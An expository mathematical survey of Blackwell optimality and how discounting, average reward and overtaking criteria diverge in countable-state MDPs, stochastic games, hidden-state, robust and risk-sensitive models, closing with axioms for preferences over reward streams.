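The stopping problem has infinitely many stationary policies, but a Blackwell optimal policy can fail to exist even when there are only two. In one example, an agent chooses at the start between a state that pays 1/2 forever and a chain of states that pays alternating blocks of 1s and 0s. The blocks switch at steps 2^(2^k) for k = 0, 1, 2, …, so the chain pays 1 at steps 0 and 1, 0 at steps 2 and 3, 1 from step 4 to step 15, 0 from step 16 to step 255, and so on.

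Multiplying the discounted value by 1 − β gives a weighted average of the rewards. The constant stream always scores 0.5, and the blocks score

(1 − β²) + (β⁴ − β¹⁶) + (β²⁵⁶ − β⁶⁵⁵³⁶) + ….

| Discount factor | Weighted average of the blocks | Better stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | blocks |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | constant |
| 0.999 | 0.79 | blocks |
| 0.9999 | 0.97 | blocks |
| 0.99999 | 0.48 | constant |
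| 0.999999 | 0.06 | constant |

The blocks have the higher value again when β is within about 10⁻¹⁰ of one. The preference keeps reversing as β approaches one because the blocks grow so quickly. If a block runs from step T to step T² and 1/(1 − β) = T^(3/2), only about 1/√T of the discount weight falls on earlier steps and almost none on later ones. As T increases, the score therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1 for some values of β and to 0 for others. The difference in value between the two policies is zero at infinitely many values of β below one, which is impossible for a nonzero ratio of polynomials. Neither policy is Blackwell optimal, or even optimal at the lowest level of Veinott's hierarchy.

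Comparing total rewards does not settle which stream is better. The blocks' lead over the constant stream is 6 after 16 steps, −114 after 256 steps and 32,526 after 65,536 steps, then falls to about −2.1 billion by the next switch. Neither stream overtakes the other for good, and averaging the leads over horizons leaves swings that grow just as fast. Average reward gives no clear answer either, because the running average of the blocks comes close to 0 and close to 1 infinitely often. The constant stream is better by the lower limit of that average and worse by the upper limit.

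*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) also gives a pair of streams that discounting does not rank in the limit. Another criterion could rank this pair, but any explicit rule that treats all steps alike and always ranks an improvement higher must leave some pairs unranked.

### A lead that averaging misses

In other cases the criteria can compare two streams but rank them differently. Suppose one stream's reward is 1 higher than another's at step 10 and 1 lower at step 11, and likewise at steps 100 and 101, 1,000 and 1,001, and so on. The first stream's cumulative lead D(T) is then 1 at T = 10, 100, 1,000, … and 0 at every other horizon.

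The first stream is strictly better under the overtaking criterion, but the two tie under average overtaking, as with the occasional interest-free loan. In that finite model the borrower has to keep track of time, whereas with infinitely many states stationary policies can produce both streams.

Discounting sides with overtaking at every β. The first stream's discounted lead is

(1 − β)(β⁹ + β⁹⁹ + β⁹⁹⁹ + …),

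which is always positive. It is 0.039 at β = 0.9, 0.013 at β = 0.99 and 0.0023 at β = 0.999. Since it shrinks to zero, the streams tie at order 0 of Veinott's hierarchy, as they do under average overtaking.

Order 1 breaks the tie. Dividing the lead by 1 − β gives 0.39, 1.28 and 2.26 at these three discount factors, and 3.26 at β = 0.9999. Each extra nine in β adds about 1, so the quotient grows like the logarithm of 1/(1 − β). For two stationary policies in a finite MDP, the quotient would have a finite limit. No series in whole powers of ρ can produce a logarithm, so at least one of the two streams has no Laurent expansion.

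Jonsson and Voorneveld show that for any two bounded streams, if one is at least as good as the other under overtaking, it is also at least as good in the limit of discounting. But a strict preference under overtaking can become a tie in the limit, as it does here.

### Separating averages from discounting

The blocks that switch at 2^(2^k) disturb averaging and discounting equally. Bishop and colleagues also constructed a stream that disturbs averaging more than discounting. It pays 0 from step k! to step 2·k! − 1, for every k, and 1 otherwise. For instance, it pays 0 from step 120 to step 239 and again from step 720 to step 1,439.

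Just after a long block of zeros, about half of all steps so far have had reward 0, so the running average is near 1/2. It then climbs back towards 1 before the next block. The discounted average falls less. If x is β raised to the power k!, the block of zeros that starts at step k! has weight x − x², which is at most 1/4, so the discounted average swings between about 3/4 and 1. The upper Cesàro and Abel limits are both 1, but the lower Cesàro limit is 1/2 and the lower Abel limit is 3/4.

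Suppose an agent chooses, at the first step, between this stream and a constant reward of c. The table compares three criteria. Average reward means the lower limit of the running average.

| Constant c | Average reward | Average overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | constant | blocks | blocks |
| 0.7 | constant | neither | blocks |
| 0.8 | constant | neither | neither |

The constant wins on average reward in every row because c is above 1/2. Average overtaking averages the cumulative leads, which amounts to averaging the rewards twice. The second averaging raises the low point from 1/2 to 2/3, so the blocks win under this criterion if c is below 2/3. Under discounting, they win if c is below 3/4.

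In the first two rows, the Blackwell-optimal policy does not maximise average reward, which never happens in a finite MDP. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, found the first counterexample in a model with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. In 1976 Flynn showed that Blackwell's and Veinott's approaches are also no longer equivalent, as in the second row, and that a policy optimal under either approach may not maximise average reward. The same paper gives conditions that rule out such cases.

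How much this matters depends on whether one measures average reward by the lower limit. Someone who judges by the upper limit prefers the blocks in all three rows. An agent that worries about being stopped at the worst possible moment would judge by the lower limit, and so has a reason to reject the Blackwell-optimal policy.

Bishop and colleagues point out that, with finitely many states, these four limits can differ for a particular policy if its rewards fluctuate wildly, but the optimal value is the same under all four. They credit Eugene Feinberg with a 1980 proof of this that holds even with infinitely many actions. Stationary policies may still fall far short of the optimal value. Suppose that each day pays 1 and that the agent chooses a whole number k, after which the process moves with probability 2⁻ᵏ to a state that pays nothing for ever. An agent that always chooses the same k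 is certain to reach that state eventually, so its average reward is 0. But an agent that starts with k = 10 and raises k by one each day has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of ever reaching it, and its expected average reward is above 0.998. This is consistent with Maitra's 1966 theorem, which guarantees only a policy that is nearly the best among stationary policies.

### Discounting in an arbitrary environment

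Hutter dropped states and transition probabilities and compared discounting with averaging on any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. He did this because real agents can suffer irreversible losses, such as losing an arm, and cannot observe everything about their situation.

The discounting is also more general. Hutter gives step k a weight γₖ, where the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and defines the value of the future from step k onwards as

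Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)/(γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + …),

where rₖ is the reward at step k. The limit in question is the one as k grows, with the weights held fixed. Blackwell's agent stays at the starting point and becomes more patient, while Hutter's agent keeps the same weights and gets older.

The outcome depends on how far ahead the agent looks. One measure of this horizon is the sum of the remaining weights divided by the current weight. For ordinary discounting, where γₖ = γᵏ, it is 1/(1 − γ) at every age k. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), it is k + 1, so an agent that is twice as old looks about twice as far ahead. With weights of 1/(k ln² k), the horizon grows faster than age. Hutter's examples show the effect of each choice.

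| Rewards | Weights | Long-run average | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | γᵏ | 1/2 | alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) |
| runs of 1s and 0s with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, … | γᵏ | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 |
| the same | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
| runs of 1s and 0s with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/(k ln² k) | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

In the second row, the runs of 1s and 0s eventually last much longer than the agent's fixed horizon, so its future looks perfect at the start of a run of 1s and worthless at the start of a run of 0s. In the last row, the horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs, even though the runs keep doubling in length and the running average never converges.

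Hutter proves that these examples follow a general pattern. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the value of the future converges to the long-run average whenever that average exists. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the long-run average converges to the limit of the value of the future whenever that limit exists. Weights that fall like a power of k, such as 1/k², meet both conditions, so one limit exists exactly when the other does. For any weights that never increase, the two limits are equal if both exist.

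The last result holds for every bounded reward sequence whose limits exist. This excludes the blocks that switch at 2^(2^k), which have no long-run average. The result is of limited use for choosing between policies, because both quantities ignore any finite number of early rewards. It compares two versions of the coarsest criterion and does not cover the finer distinctions that bias and Blackwell optimality make.

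Hutter favours power weights because they avoid an arbitrary fixed horizon. An agent using them looks further ahead as it ages without abandoning its earlier plans, because the weight of each date never changes.

### Conditions that restore the theory

In the stopping problem, the discount-optimal policies converge to never stopping, but their average rewards tend to 1 while never stopping earns 0. Recovering the finite theory requires conditions under which the values of policies converge whenever the policies do. The failures with countably many states involve processes that keep moving to new states or settle arbitrarily far out, so most of the conditions in the literature force the process to keep coming back.

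Derman gave an early condition for optimality under average reward alone. If the bias equation has a solution with the same gain in every state and bounded relative values, then the policy that takes the maximising action in each state is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. The proof shows that the best total reward over n steps differs from n times the gain by at most a constant, so no policy can have a higher long-run average. The theorem's weakness is that one must already know the solution, or at least that it is bounded, to apply it.

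Hordijk and Sladky start from the transition probabilities instead. Their condition, of a kind named after the mathematician Liapunov, singles out one state, 0, and requires a sequence of non-negative functions y₀, y₁, y₂, … of the state. The first, y₀, is at least 1 and at least as large as any reward available in the state, ignoring its sign. Each later function satisfies

yₘ₊₁(i) ≥ yₘ(i) + the sum of p(i, j) yₘ₊₁(j) over all states j other than 0,

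for every state i and every available choice of transition probabilities p. The functions must also be finite, and their expected value at the next state must vary continuously with the policy.

The inequality means that y₁(i) is at least the largest expected total of y₀ that any policy can collect between leaving state i and reaching state 0. Likewise, y₂ bounds the expected total of y₁, and so on. If y₀ is 1 everywhere, y₁ bounds the expected time to reach state 0, y₂ involves the average square of that time, and later functions involve higher powers. So the process must return to state 0 under every policy, and very long absences must be rare enough that all these averages are finite.

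Queues usually meet this condition if the server can keep up with arrivals. If the server handles one customer per step and admits no new ones, a queue of i customers takes i steps to empty, so y₁(i) = i. Adding i, i − 1, i − 2 and so on gives y₂(i) = i(i + 1)/2. Hordijk and Sladky report that for queueing models in general, the functions are polynomials, each one degree higher than the last. Rewards may grow with queue length, because y₀ only has to be finite in each state. The condition also covers inventory models in which customers wait for items that are out of stock.

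Under this condition, the discounted value has a Laurent expansion to any finite number of terms. For every n, a stationary n-discount optimal policy exists, and for stationary policies n-discount optimality is equivalent to the matching criterion based on repeated averaging. The equivalence also holds for policies that change over time if each state has finitely many actions, or under a somewhat weaker technical assumption. The condition is restrictive because it requires a common state. In a finite MDP, it holds only if every stationary policy can reach state 0 from every state, which excludes multichain problems.

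The Doeblin condition avoids that restriction. In *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes Under the Doeblin Conditions*, Kadota (1979) requires each stationary policy to have a finite set of states K, a number of steps l and a probability c above zero such that, from any starting state, the process is in K after l steps with probability at least c. The process may have several separate sets of states that it keeps returning to, so the gain can depend on the starting state.

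Every finite MDP satisfies the Doeblin condition, since K can contain all the states. The queue that serves one customer per step does not, because the number of steps it needs to reach K grows with its length. The Doeblin condition therefore suits models in which a sudden reset is always possible, such as a machine that may fail at any age. The Liapunov condition is a better fit when the process drifts back gradually.

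With finitely many actions in each state and bounded rewards, Kadota obtains the complete Laurent series for every stationary policy. The series converges for all interest rates below a positive threshold, which may differ between policies. For each policy, the sums of the differences Pᵗ − P∗ over the first n steps have a bound that does not depend on n. To compare infinitely many policies at once, Kadota also requires that one such bound work for all of them.

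If it does, a convergent sequence of policies has convergent gains and biases. Discount-optimal policies then have a limit, as β approaches one, that is stationary and 0-discount optimal. This fails in the stopping problem. Two standard methods also work, in that policy improvement never lowers the gain, and the best total over n steps, divided by n, tends to the optimal gain.

In *Average, Sensitive and Blackwell Optimal Policies in Denumerable Markov Decision Chains* (1988), Dekker and Hordijk removed the requirements that rewards be bounded and that the chains have special structure, such as a common state or a single recurrent class. They do assume that rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the action, and that the set of actions in each state is compact. Roughly, compactness means that any sequence of actions has a subsequence that converges to an action in the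 set. It rules out Maitra's one-state example, where the rewards approach 1 but no action gives a reward of 1. Every finite model meets their further conditions, so their results extend the whole finite theory. They solve the n-discount optimality equations for every n under the same conditions that give an optimal average reward.

Blackwell optimality is harder to establish with infinitely many states than in a finite MDP, where the comparison stops after at most as many orders as there are states. Yushkevich (1996), in *Blackwell optimal policies in countable dynamic programming without aperiodicity assumptions*, treated countable models whose chains may be periodic. Hordijk and Yushkevich (1999), in *Blackwell optimality in the class of stationary policies in Markov decision chains*, allowed unbounded rewards and very general state spaces, such as the real line. They proved that some stationary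 policy is Blackwell optimal among all stationary policies, including randomised ones, and gave a policy improvement algorithm that compares coefficients in dictionary order. In the second part of the study, they proved that such a policy is also Blackwell optimal among all history-dependent policies, and replaced some of their assumptions with recurrence and drift conditions that are easier to check in applications.

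These theorems use a weaker definition of "Blackwell optimal". In a finite MDP, a Blackwell optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state once the discount factor exceeds a single threshold. Hordijk and Yushkevich let that threshold depend on the starting state and the policy being compared.

The difference appears even with three states. In the earlier example, action n pays 1/n and has probability 1 − 1/n² of reaching a state that pays 1 forever. Adding a limiting action that pays 0 and is certain to reach that state makes the set of actions compact, with rewards and probabilities that vary continuously. The limiting action is better than action n for every β above n/(n + 1), so it is Blackwell optimal in the weaker sense. But this threshold approaches one as n grows, so at every β below one some action beats the limiting action. At β = 0.99, for example,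 action 198 is better by about 0.0025. An agent that solves the discounted problem will therefore never find the limiting action, however close to one it sets the discount factor.

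## Hidden states, opponents and uncertain models, 1969 to 2026

A system with only two or three states can also lack a Blackwell-optimal policy if an opponent acts on it too, if the agent cannot see the state or does not know the transition probabilities, or if the agent cares about risk. Blackwell's proof requires a finite list of policies, an optimal policy on that list at every β, and differences in value between policies that stop changing sign as β approaches one. Most of these extensions break one of the three conditions.

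### Players who move in turn

In a zero-sum stochastic game, one player receives the rewards and the other pays them. Suppose first that only one player has a choice in each state. For example, the receiver can take 3 and end the game, or pass the move to the payer. One step later, the payer must either pay 5 once or start paying 1 at every step forever.

Passing is worth the smaller of β/(1 − β) and 5β. The receiver therefore takes the 3 when β is below 0.75 and passes when it is higher. The payer prefers to pay 1 forever when β is below 0.8 and to pay 5 once when it is higher. Above 0.8 neither player's choice changes, so both have Blackwell-optimal strategies.

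Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved in *Stochastic Games with Perfect Information and Time Average Payoff* (1969) that such strategies exist in every finite game of this kind. Blackwell's argument carries over almost unchanged. Since the players never choose at the same moment, neither needs to randomise, and for each β both have an optimal strategy among finitely many stationary ones. Each pair of stationary strategies has a value that is a ratio of polynomials in β, so the difference between two such values is either always zero or zero at only finitely many β. Above the last of these isolated zeros, no difference changes sign, so if neither player gains by switching to another stationary strategy at one β, neither gains at any higher β. History-dependent strategies don't help, because a player who faces a fixed stationary strategy is solving an ordinary MDP. As in an MDP, there is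 a threshold for β, which later researchers bounded.

### Players who move at the same time

Suppose a player is hiding from an opponent who has one snowball. Each day the player hides or runs for home, and the opponent simultaneously waits or throws. Running home earns a reward of 1 unless the opponent throws, in which case the game ends with no reward. If the opponent throws while the player is hiding, the player gets home safely and earns 1. If the player hides and the opponent waits, the game repeats the next day. If v is the value of the game at the start of a day, the player's payoffs are as follows.

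| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | βv | 1 |
| Run | 1 | 0 |

A predictable player does badly, so the player runs with some probability x. This yields (1 − x)βv + x if the opponent waits and 1 − x if the opponent throws. At the best x the two are equal, and both equal v. Hence x = 1 − v, and substituting this into the first expression gives

βv² − 2v + 1 = 0, so v = 1/(1 + √(1 − β)).

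The value v is not a ratio of polynomials in β. If it were, 1/v − 1 = √(1 − β) would be one too, and its square, 1 − β, would have only zeros of even order. But 1 − β has a simple zero at β = 1. In an MDP, fixing a policy gives linear equations for the value. Here the optimal probabilities depend on v, so the equation for v is quadratic.

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg showed in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976) that, near β = 1, the value of any finite stochastic game is a series in powers of (1 − β)^(1/M) for some whole number M. In the snowball game M is 2, and the series begins 1 − √(1 − β) + (1 − β). Their proof treats the optimality conditions as a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and uses a theorem of Alfred Tarski to solve the system in series of this kind instead of ordinary numbers. Near β = 1, such a series has the same sign as its first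 nonzero term, so these values do not oscillate.

There is still no Blackwell-optimal strategy in the snowball game. A player who runs on the first day with probability above 1 − v gets less than v if the opponent throws at once. A player who runs with a lower probability gets less than v if the opponent waits and then plays well. An optimal strategy must therefore run on the first day with probability exactly 1 − v, which is 0.091 at β = 0.99 and 0.0099 at β = 0.9999. This probability is different at every β, so no strategy is optimal for more than one discount factor. However, running with probability 0.01 every day is close to optimal for every β above 0.9999, since it guarantees 0.99.

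In 1968, Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson studied a game called the Big Match. Each day the opponent secretly picks heads or tails, and the player continues or stops. Continuing earns 1 if the pick is tails and 0 if it is heads. Stopping fixes the reward for that day and all later ones, at 1 if the pick is heads and 0 if it is tails. For every discount factor β, the player can guarantee an expected discounted total equivalent to 1/2 a day by stopping each day with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β), which is 0.0099 at β = 0.99.

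The discount-optimal strategy has a worst-case long-run average reward of 0, however close β is to one. Against an opponent who always picks tails, a player with any fixed positive chance of stopping eventually stops and earns 0 from then on. A player who never stops earns 0 if the opponent always picks heads. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) recount in *Beyond discounted returns* that varying the stopping probability on a fixed schedule does not help against an opponent who can respond to it. Blackwell and Ferguson showed that a player who adjusts to the opponent's past picks can guarantee an average reward as close to 1/2 as desired.

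### Hidden states

An agent may be unable to see the state even when it has no opponent. Suppose it doesn't see its rewards either, and after each action gets only a signal whose probabilities depend on the state and the action. From its past actions and signals it can compute a belief, the probability of each state. The belief can serve as the state of a new, fully observed MDP, but there can be infinitely many beliefs even with two hidden states.

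In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (2002), Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille gave an example with two states and no signals. It can be pictured as a machine that is idle at first and, once started, runs forever. Each day the agent either presses the switch, which gives no reward and starts an idle machine with probability 1/2, or tries to collect, which gives a reward of 1 if the machine is running. The agent never learns whether the machine has started.

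After k presses, the machine is still idle with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Pressing k times and then collecting for ever is worth

βᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)/(1 − β).

The best number of presses, k, is 3 at β = 0.9, 6 at β = 0.99 and 9 at β = 0.999. For any fixed k, k + 1 presses are better than k when β is close enough to 1, but an agent that presses forever earns nothing.

Spreading out the presses is not optimal either. If the agent ever collects one day and presses the next, it would do better for β near one to press first, because collecting is more likely to succeed after the press. Randomising over sequences of actions cannot help, since a mixture is optimal only if the sequences in it are. Therefore no strategy is optimal for every β near one.

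Pressing ten times and then collecting for ever is approximately optimal. The agent has only one chance in 1,024 of never earning anything, and the strategy's value, multiplied by 1 − β to put it on a per-step scale, is within 0.001 of the best possible for every β close enough to one. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that every finite problem with hidden states has such strategies. For any ε above zero and any initial belief, a single strategy is within ε of the best per-step value for all β close enough to one, and within ε of the best average reward over every sufficiently long finite horizon.

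Even this can fail in general MDPs with countably many states. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin constructed one in which the best average reward over long horizons and the best scaled discounted value tend to different limits. This failure does not occur with beliefs, because similar beliefs have similar values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the initial belief changes a strategy's average reward by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. A plan that works well from one belief thus works almost as well from nearby beliefs, and finitely many beliefs are enough to approximate all the others. Rosenberg and colleagues can therefore build their strategy from optimal plans for long finite horizons.

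The tolerance ε is a loss per step, so the result is much weaker than Blackwell's near optimality. For a fixed ε, the total discounted loss can grow like 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.999, for example, a loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 1. A single strategy that meets the standard for every ε would correspond roughly to a gain-optimal policy in an ordinary MDP.

In the machine example, one such strategy is to press on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on and collect on all other days. The machine then eventually starts with probability one, and pressing becomes too rare to affect the average. This strategy requires the agent to track the date. Collecting leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so a deterministic rule based on belief alone would never press again once it had collected. A randomised rule can work without the date by pressing with probability 1/n whenever the probability that the machine is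 idle lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n.

Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether every problem has a single strategy that works for all ε. They proved that in problems without signals, a deterministic strategy based only on belief can come within any given ε of the optimal value, but they could not determine whether this is also true with signals.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the agent sees the state but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, perhaps because it has estimated them from limited data. It judges each policy by its worst case, as if an adversary chose the probabilities. A policy is then Blackwell optimal if it has the highest worst-case discounted value for every β close enough to one.

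The type of game depends on what the adversary can respond to. An sa-rectangular model has a separate uncertainty set for each state and action, so the adversary in effect moves after seeing the action, and the game has alternating moves. In an s-rectangular model, the adversary chooses the probabilities for all the actions in a state together, before it knows which one the agent's randomisation will select, so the moves are simultaneous.

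Grand-Clément and colleagues work out which kinds of set guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy.

| Uncertainty set | Blackwell-optimal policy |
|---|---|
| known probabilities | always exists |
| sa-rectangular, with finitely many corners | always exists |
| sa-rectangular, closed and definable | always exists |
| sa-rectangular, any closed set | may not exist |
| s-rectangular, even with finitely many corners | may not exist |

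If an sa-rectangular set has finitely many corners, the adversary needs to consider only those corners, and the argument for games with alternating moves applies. A curved set gives the adversary infinitely many choices to consider. For example, suppose a state pays 0 and the process can leave it for either a bad state, which pays −1 forever, or a neutral state, which pays 0 forever. At each step, the adversary picks the probability q of leaving and can send the process to the bad state with probability up to D(q) = q(1 − q). The fraction of departures that go to the bad state can therefore be as high as 1 − q, which increases as q decreases.

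Discounting makes the adversary balance this danger against delay. On the per-step scale, the agent's worst-case loss is the maximum over q of

βD(q)/(1 − β + βq),

which the adversary reaches at q = √(1 − β)/(1 + √(1 − β)). This happens to be the probability of running in the snowball game. As β approaches one, q tends to zero and the loss tends to 1. At q = 0, however, the process never leaves and the agent loses nothing. The adversary can therefore push the average reward as close to −1 as it likes, but cannot make it exactly −1.

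In the counterexample, the agent has two actions, each with a chain of straight lines in place of the curve D. One chain touches the curve at q = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, … and the other at q = 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, …, and each lies below it at every other point between 0 and 1. The adversary's best point on the original curve is q = 1/(n + 1) when β = 1 − 1/n². At each of these discount factors, exactly one chain passes through that point, and the action with that chain is worse.

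| β | Loss from first action | Loss from second action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.321 | 0.333 | first |
| 8/9 | 0.500 | 0.492 | second |
| 15/16 | 0.595 | 0.600 | first |
| 24/25 | 0.667 | 0.664 | second |

The better action keeps alternating as β approaches one, so neither action is Blackwell optimal. Policies that randomise or use the history aren't Blackwell optimal either, because the better action is the only optimal choice at each of these discount factors. However, the difference between the two actions' worst-case values tends to zero, even without scaling by 1 − β, so both meet Blackwell's older standard of near optimality.

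This construction needs boundaries with infinitely many corners, which few people would use in a model. Grand-Clément and colleagues exclude them by requiring the uncertainty set to be definable, which roughly means that it can be described by finitely many polynomials and exponentials, possibly with extra variables that are then eliminated. A definable function of one variable cannot oscillate forever, because its domain splits into finitely many pieces on which it is constant, rising or falling. They show that if the uncertainty set is definable, each stationary policy's worst-case value is a definable function of β. The difference between two such values therefore has a fixed sign near β = 1, and the rest of Blackwell's proof still works. Definable sets include those that limit the distance from an estimated distribution by most of the usual measures, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence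 and Wasserstein distance.

In sa-rectangular models with any closed uncertainty set, some deterministic stationary policy has a worst-case value per step that, for any ε > 0, is within ε of the best possible when β is close enough to one. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the deterministic stationary policies with this property are exactly those with the highest worst-case average reward. The standard is therefore coarse, and in an ordinary MDP an agent who turns down the initial 1,000 also meets it.

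In the s-rectangular case, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist even when the uncertainty set has a simple boundary. The snowball game becomes a robust MDP if the adversary chooses the probability of a throw. The uncertainty set is then a line segment, which has only two corners, but the optimal stationary policy is to run with a probability that is different for every β. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some models whose uncertainty sets have finitely many corners have no Blackwell optimal policy, stationary or not.

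Unlike true games, robust models usually require the adversary to fix the probabilities once and for all. This restriction does not change the optimal value under discounting, but it can under average reward. In the Big Match, suppose the adversary must pick tails with the same probability p every day. The agent can toss a coin on the first day to decide between stopping at once and never stopping. Stopping gives an average of 1 − p and never stopping gives p, so this plan guarantees an expected average of 1/2 whatever p is. A true opponent would defeat it by picking tails on the first day and heads from then on.

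### Agents that care about risk

Under the risk-sensitive criterion of Pitera and Stettner, the best policy for a given β may have to change over time. A negative γ means aversion to risk, and for γ near zero the criterion is approximately the mean of the total discounted reward plus γ/2 times its variance. A risk-averse agent's penalty for a gamble grows more than proportionally with the gamble's size, so the agent may avoid a risk today that it would accept later, when discounting has made it smaller.

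Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, illustrate this with a repeated lottery. Every second step, the agent can enter for a prize of 7, which arrives one step later. It can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, enter free for a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and have a 20 per cent chance. With γ = −1 and β = 0.95, the three options contribute the following amounts to the agent's criterion.

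| Lottery | Pay 1 | Free | Receive 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| fourth | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| fifth | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The lotteries are independent, so their contributions add up and the agent can choose the best option each time. It takes the sure payment in the first four lotteries and pays for the better odds from the fifth on. This policy is worth about 22.8, while the best stationary policy, which always pays for the better odds, is worth 21.4.

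The stakes shrink more slowly when β is closer to one, so the switch comes later. The agent takes the sure payment 20 times before switching at β = 0.99 and about 195 times at β = 0.999. At any given lottery, it therefore takes the sure payment if β is close enough to one. Always taking the sure payment is also the best policy for the risk-sensitive average. But at every β below one, the agent eventually starts paying for better odds, as a risk-neutral agent would from the start.

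In *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024) proved that the first pattern holds generally, so the discount-optimal rule at any fixed step becomes optimal for the risk-sensitive average. Their theorem needs only mixing conditions, which limit how much the starting state can matter later. These conditions are weaker than Pitera and Stettner's assumption that transition probabilities are positive.

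The proof is by contradiction and does not use ratios of polynomials. Suppose the result failed at step n for a sequence of discount factors rising to one. Because there are finitely many rules, the discount-optimal policies would use the same suboptimal rule at that step for infinitely many of these factors. As these factors approach one, the discounted optimality equations converge to the equation for the risk-sensitive average, and the limit shows that the rule is optimal, which is a contradiction.

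The second pattern is also general. The 2026 paper shows that, for any β below one and any γ, some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps. Stratton Jaquette had stated this in 1976, but Bäuerle and colleagues found parts of his proof hard to verify and wrote a new one. The policy's final rule would also be optimal without risk sensitivity. If several rules tie on the mean, a slightly risk-averse agent picks the one with the lowest second moment, breaks any remaining tie by the highest third moment, and so on, in a dictionary order like Veinott's for coefficients.

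In the lottery problem, the final rule is also optimal for the risk-sensitive average when γ lies between −0.67 and 0.43. Outside that range the two optimal rules differ, and the connection between discounting and averaging is much weaker than in an ordinary MDP. At γ = −1, always taking the sure payment is optimal for the average but worth only 15.6 at β = 0.95. As β approaches one, its shortfall from the discounted optimum grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β), so the shortfall per step does not shrink to zero.

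### What happens to Blackwell's proof

| Setting | What the finite proof loses |
|---|---|
| Players move in turn | nothing |
| Players move at the same time | the finite list, because optimal strategies randomise with probabilities that depend on β |
| Hidden states | the finite list, because there can be infinitely many beliefs |
| Uncertain model, sa-rectangular | the limit on sign changes, unless the set is definable |
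| Uncertain model, s-rectangular | the finite list, for the same reason as with simultaneous moves |
| Sensitivity to risk | an optimal policy on the list, because the stationary policies may all be worse than one that changes over time |

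## Which preferences lead to these criteria: axioms from 2018

In a finite MDP, some stationary policy is always average overtaking optimal. That alone is a weak reason to adopt the criterion, because an agent that cared only about the first reward would also always have a best policy. A better reason would be that the criterion follows from preferences the agent already has. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 which preferences lead to discounting, and William Brock did the same for overtaking in 1970. Jonsson and Voorneveld did so for the limit of discounting in 2018, and *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) extended their result to the reward streams that stationary policies produce in finite MDPs.

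The agent has preferences over bounded reward streams u = (u₀, u₁, u₂, …). The notation u ≽ v means that the agent considers u at least as good as v, u ≻ v that it considers u strictly better, and u ~ v that it considers them equally good. Preferences must be transitive, but the agent may be unable to compare some pairs of streams.

### Five axioms

1. Monotonicity: if uₜ ≥ vₜ in every period t and uₜ > vₜ in at least one, then u ≻ v.
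2. Anonymity: if u is v with two of its entries swapped, then u ~ v.
3. Consistency with finite truncations: let u[n] be u with every reward after the first n replaced by 0. If u[n] ≻ v[n] for every n from some point on, then u ≽ v.
4. Stationarity: for any reward c, (c, u) ≽ (c, v) exactly when u ≽ v.
5. Additivity: if u ≽ v, then u + w ≽ v + w for every bounded stream w.

Monotonicity rules out average reward, which ignores an improvement in a single period. Under anonymity, a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, as if β = 1. If the periods are generations, the agent must treat them equally. The truncation axiom is a weaker form of one that Brock used to connect decisions about infinite plans with those about long finite ones.

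Stationarity comes from Koopmans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong without it. Each day an agent either plays, which is worth 0.5, or works, which is worth 0.3. It discounts play by a factor of 0.5 a day and work by a factor of 0.9, and adds up the two values. Working every day is worth 3.00, playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, and playing for two days before working is worth 3.18. So today the agent wants to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00. Stationarity excludes this reversal because it requires that putting the same day of play in front of two plans leave their order unchanged.

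Additivity is the most demanding of the five. By anonymity, (1, 0, 0, …) ~ (0, 1, 0, …). Adding 1 to the first period of both gives (2, 0, 0, …) ~ (1, 1, 0, …), so the agent doesn't care whether rewards are spread evenly. In general, moving any amount from one period to another makes no difference. With monotonicity, this means that if two streams differ in only finitely many periods, the agent ranks them by their totals over those periods. Someone who wants to avoid bad years, or who gives priority to the worst-off generation, would have to build that concern into the rewards or reject the axiom.

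### The price of a delay

Suppose an agent can have a stream u now, or receive a single payment c and have u start one period later. What payment would make the two equally good? The compensation principle of Jonsson and Voorneveld answers that it is the stream's long-run average ū, whenever that average exists:

(ū, u) ~ u.

For a constant stream, monotonicity already gives this answer. If the reward in u is 5 in every period, the delayed stream is worse than u when the compensation is less than 5 and better when it is more. If u has only finitely many nonzero rewards, its average is 0 and the delay needs no compensation, as anonymity requires.

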